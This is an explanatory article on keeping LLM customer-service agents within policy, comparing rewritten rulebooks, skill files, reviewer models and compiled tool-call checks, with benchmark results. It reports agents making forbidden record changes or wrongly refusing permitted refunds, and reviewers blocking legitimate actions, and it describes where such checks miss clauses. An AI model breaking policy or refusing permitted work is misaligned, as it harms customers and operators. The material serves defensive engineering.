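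The effect of summarising also depends on how the rule reaches the model. Summarising caused no additional violations when the rule was in the system prompt, because the software left that text untouched. It raised violations by 50 points when the rule was in a user's message and by 33 points when it came from a tool. A handbook that the agent opens as a file arrives through a tool, so the software may compress it.

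Chen's agents had to act at once and couldn't look the rule up again. An agent with a handbook on file can reopen it if it can still see a reminder to do so. Yue believed her instruction existed only in the conversation. If so, her agent had nothing to reopen.

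## Reducing the errors: rewriting the rulebook and checking actions

Each remedy can prevent only some of the errors. Rewriting the rulebook makes the right clause easier to find. A check just before the agent acts can stop a wrong action, whatever caused it, but doesn't help when the agent wrongly refuses to act.

| Remedy | Errors it can reduce | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions and definitions placed beside the rule | Search, selection | Vague wording, wrong calculations |
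| An index of rules | Search, selection | Clauses missing from the index |
| Quoting the governing clause before acting | Selection | Clauses the agent never found |
| A second model that reviews each action | All four kinds, if they lead to a forbidden action | Wrong refusals |
| A fixed check on each tool call | All four kinds, for rules in the check | Wrong refusals, rules missing from the check |

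These remedies leave the model unchanged, unlike DynaRule or training a policy into the model, so a company can use them with a model it rents.

### The refund policy, rewritten

The earphones case depends on four clauses in four sections. The version below puts them in one place.

| Clause | New text |
|---|---|
| Index | Private customer returning an item: 4.1. Business customer returning an item: 5.1. Any other request: pass it to a manager. |
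| 4.1 | *Private customers only.* The customer may return any item except opened earphones within 30 days of delivery for a full refund. For opened earphones returned within 30 days, the shop gives store credit for half the purchase price and no refund. "Opened" means that the manufacturer's seal is broken, even if nobody has used the item. |
| 5.1 | *Business customers only.* The same terms as 4.1, written out in full, with 14 days instead of 30. |

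An agent that finds clause 4.1 now also has the exception and the definition, and no longer needs a precedence clause. The opening words distinguish 4.1 from 5.1. The drawback is that both clauses now contain the terms for earphones, so anyone who changes those terms has to edit both.

The rewrite also changes the policy. The old clause 6.3 had no time limit and took priority over section 4, so read literally, it let a customer return opened earphones for store credit even after a year. The new text limits this to 30 days. The shop has to decide which policy it wants, and the test author then has to recheck the gold rules and outcomes.

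### From tagged rules to skill files

Zhu, Xue and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to organise rules for a model in *Large Language Models can Learn Rules*. They had models work out rules, such as how family relations combine, from examples, and put up to 500 of these rules in the prompt. GPT-4 struggled to find the right rule in a long unstructured list, so they grouped the rules in a hierarchy and tagged each group, which let the model name the group before it picked a rule. In the refund policy, a model might name "returns", then "private customers", then clause 4.1.

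GPT-4's accuracy rose from 50.6% to 64.3% on family relations and from 57.4% to 78.4% on arithmetic in unfamiliar number systems. Those gains come from the whole method, including the learned rules, so they don't measure the effect of the tags alone.

Lim, Sharudin and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, ran a newer test on the 97 banking tasks of τ-Knowledge. They compared three versions of the same agent:

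- **No added procedure.** The agent has only the benchmark's normal instructions.
- **Skill files.** Three files in plain language, about 4,600 tokens in total, stay in the prompt. One is an index that lists each banking operation with its preconditions, its tools and the required order. The others explain how to run the conversation and how to search.
- **Procedure in code.** A program moves the agent through fixed phases, such as verification, planning and execution, and allows only certain tools in each.

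Five models attempted each task once per version, both with the gold documents in the prompt and with embedding search. The table gives success rates.

| Model | Gold: none | Gold: skills | Gold: code | Search: none | Search: skills | Search: code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 46.2% | 48.4% | 20.0% | 21.1% | 20.0% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 52.7% | 49.5% | 38.8% | 14.7% | 18.9% | 13.7% |
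| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 28.1% | 28.1% | 14.7% | 5.2% | 10.4% | 6.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.0% | 15.6% | 5.3% | 6.2% | 6.2% | 4.2% |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 20.8% | 17.7% | 18.8% | 7.3% | 14.6% | 9.4% |

On average, skill files lowered success by about three points with the gold documents and raised it by about three points with search. Lim and colleagues conclude that written procedures help when they supply information that the search missed, and add little when the agent already has it.

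That is plausible, but the evidence is modest. No single model improved significantly, and the test behind the conclusion pools the results of all five models as if they had attempted different tasks. The index also includes a warning that a pending dispute blocks a credit limit increase, a common trap in these tasks that Shi and colleagues had already published. A company can reasonably put known traps in its own index, but it should measure the improvement on new cases.

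Skill files did improve individual actions, raising the share of record changes with the right details in all ten comparisons, by 1 to 11 percentage points. But a typical task requires eight such changes, and one mistake fails it, so these improvements rarely turned a failed task into a successful one. With search, skill files raised DeepSeek-v4-Pro's cost per task only from 2.2 to 2.3 cents, while the coded procedure raised it to 7.2 cents.

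Lim and colleagues designed the coded procedure to stop agents from changing records before verifying the customer's identity. The program relied on the phase it had assigned to the conversation, so a wrong assignment could let a forbidden change through. The researchers then dropped the phases and applied the same rule directly to every tool that changes records. In this version, DeepSeek-v4-Pro made 467 changes with the gold documents, none before verification. Its success rate was 49.0%, about the same as without the rule, and its cost per task rose from 0.9 to 2.2 cents.

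Policy notes can also go in a tool's description, as they do in the system in *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026). For example, a shop could add "opened earphones: store credit only, see 4.1" to the description of its refund tool. Software normally sends tool descriptions to the model with every request, so this should help with rules that an agent reads early and later fails to apply, or that disappear when the software summarises the conversation.

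### PolicyGuard: a second model reviews each action

*POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) places a reviewing model between the agent and its tools. Whenever the agent proposes a call that would change a record, the reviewer reads the conversation and the policy, then either allows the call or blocks it and tells the agent what is missing. In one version, the reviewer also gets a checklist for each tool, which a language model wrote from the policy. The checklist for booking a flight includes offering travel insurance and getting the customer's agreement to the full details.

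The researchers ran the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench four times each, using the same model as agent and reviewer. The table gives pass^4. The last column is for ToolGuard, a system of fixed checks.

| Agent | No review | Policy only | Policy and checklist | ToolGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 48% | 58% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 74% | 78% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 50% | 60% | 44% |

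Most of the improvement came from the 24 tasks in which the agent should refuse. With the checklist, all three agents handled all 24 correctly in every run, compared with 18, 23 and 18 without review. Results on the 26 tasks that require an action hardly changed. The checklist beat the policy alone by only two to five tasks per model, which could be chance. On shop and telecom tasks, the reviewer with a checklist gained one task out of 114 in each domain.

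The reviewer with the checklist blocked 37% to 58% of the proposed changes. On the tasks that require an action, it blocked changes 95 times with GPT-5.4, 93 times with Sonnet and 164 times with Gemini. Some blocks were justified because the agent had skipped a step. Kang and colleagues examined selected cases but did not count how many blocks were wrong. In one case, the Gemini reviewer rejected the reply "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead" because it wasn't the literal answer "yes". The agent had completed that task in all four runs without review, but only once with review.

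Review with the checklist raised the cost of the airline runs by 7% to 21%. It also added 13 seconds to the average task for GPT-5.4, 19 for Sonnet and 45 for Gemini. When the smaller GPT-5.4-mini did the review, GPT-5.4 ran almost as fast as without review but gained 6 points instead of 12.

The reviewer needs the conversation as well as the policy. When the researchers gave the reviewer the policy but not the conversation, GPT-5.4 succeeded in none of its 104 runs on tasks that require an action. The reviewer could not tell whether the customer had agreed to anything.

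Kang and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 review its own proposed calls against the policy and checklist. Its pass^4 rose from 46% to 50%, while with a separate reviewer it was 58%. Self-review resembles asking an agent to quote the governing clause before it acts. The gain from self-review was only two tasks, but quoting the clause adds little work.

### Compiling clauses into fixed checks

A fixed check is an ordinary program that inspects each proposed tool call and blocks it if it breaks a rule. A developer can write one by hand or have a language model produce it from the policy, as in ToolGuard, which Zwerdling and colleagues introduced in 2025. Compilation of this kind works roughly as follows:

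1. Software splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model turns each clause into a condition and lists the tools that the condition restricts.
3. Software tests the result. ToolGuard rewrites its programs until they pass tests based on examples of compliance and violation, which a language model also writes.
4. While the agent works, the program compares each proposed call with the conditions. If it blocks the call, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

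To enforce clause 4.1, a check could block any cash refund for earphones when the shop's records show a broken seal.

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) found in *NOMOS* that the third step matters a great deal. Their compiler turned a clause on identifying the customer first into a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had identified the customer, including the two tools that identify customers. Structural faults appeared in 29 of the 79 draft rules for the airline and 7 of the 53 for the shop. The software caught them by comparing each rule with the list of tools and the details each tool accepts.

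With the repaired checks, the share of a small model's record changes that broke a rule fell from 66.3% to 2.6% on airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% on shop tasks. The starting figures assume that every change needs its own confirmation. If one "yes" can cover several announced changes, they drop to 36.8% and 13.6%. Pass^4 on the airline tasks rose from 21.2% to 34.4%, while success on the shop tasks barely changed. Each check took about three microseconds. A reviewer modelled on PolicyGuard achieved a similar success rate but made runs 74% longer.

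Hand-written checks can also raise success rates. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, wrote four for the airline tasks. GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new runs gave almost the same gain. GPT-5.2's rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, though the researchers didn't repeat that test. The cancellation check accounted for most of GPT-4o-mini's improvement and was right all 161 times it blocked an action, but the baggage check was wrong in 40 of its 42 blocks.

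A faulty check can therefore make an agent perform worse. In Kang and colleagues' test, ToolGuard blocked so many legitimate changes that Sonnet's pass^4 fell by 14 points. A developer can look for such faults by replaying old conversations through the checks and reviewing what they block in successful runs.

### Which rules a program can check

Reddy and colleagues limit their method to rules that a program can check using the details of the call and the current database, such as "at most five passengers". This excludes rules that require legal interpretation or human judgement. In the refund policy, a program can look up whether a seal is broken, but someone first has to decide whether a half-unstuck seal counts as broken.

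Kang and colleagues divided the airline policy into 43 requirements. They classified 14 as depending only on the details of the tool call and another 10 as requiring only a look at a record. The other 19 depend on the conversation, such as whether the customer asked for compensation. A program can check some of these with a simple rule, such as looking for a "yes" in the customer's last message, but a reviewing model handles varied wording better. A sensible division is to use fixed checks for the first 24 requirements and a reviewing model for the rest.

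### When the compiler misses a clause

Whoever compiles a policy into a check has to find the applicable clauses, just as the agent does. If the compiler of the old refund policy encodes clause 4.1 but overlooks the exception in clause 6.3, the check will let the $80 refund through every time. An agent that reads the policy afresh on each run might sometimes notice the exception.

This happened in the shop tasks, where 21 of the 40 violations that remained with the checks of Yu, Kim and Choi involved two clauses that the compiler had never encoded. One covers where a refund may go, and the other covers exchanging an item for itself. The hand-written rules that the researchers used to count violations had not fully covered those clauses either. They found this gap when another model reviewed a sample of calls, and correcting the hand-written rules raised the measured violation rate from 3.3%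 to 6.9%.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) checks each call an agent makes against a policy written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Agents without the check executed at least 33 calls that the Lean policy forbids, and agents with it executed none. But the guarantee covers only the Lean version, which may leave out a clause of the original policy.

PolicyGuard's reviewer reads the original policy alongside the checklist, so it can catch mistakes in the checklist, although it may miss them. The airline checklist covered 34 of the 43 requirements exactly and eight partly. It left out the ban on changing cabin after the customer has flown part of the trip, and it gave some passengers three free bags instead of four.

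Neither method helps when the agent should have acted and didn't. If it refuses a private customer's return of a kettle after 20 days because it applied the business rule, it makes no tool call, so there is nothing to block. *PolicyGuide* partly addresses this by tracking the steps a request requires and prompting the agent about missing ones before it proposes an action. A shop could also send refusals to a reviewer, though this would take more model calls.

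A developer can find missing checks by listing every clause next to the check that enforces it and marking the clauses that have none. The developer can then test each check without the agent, using one action that the clause permits and one that it forbids. Whoever writes these tests should work from the original policy, because tests based on the compiled rules would miss any clause that those rules omit.
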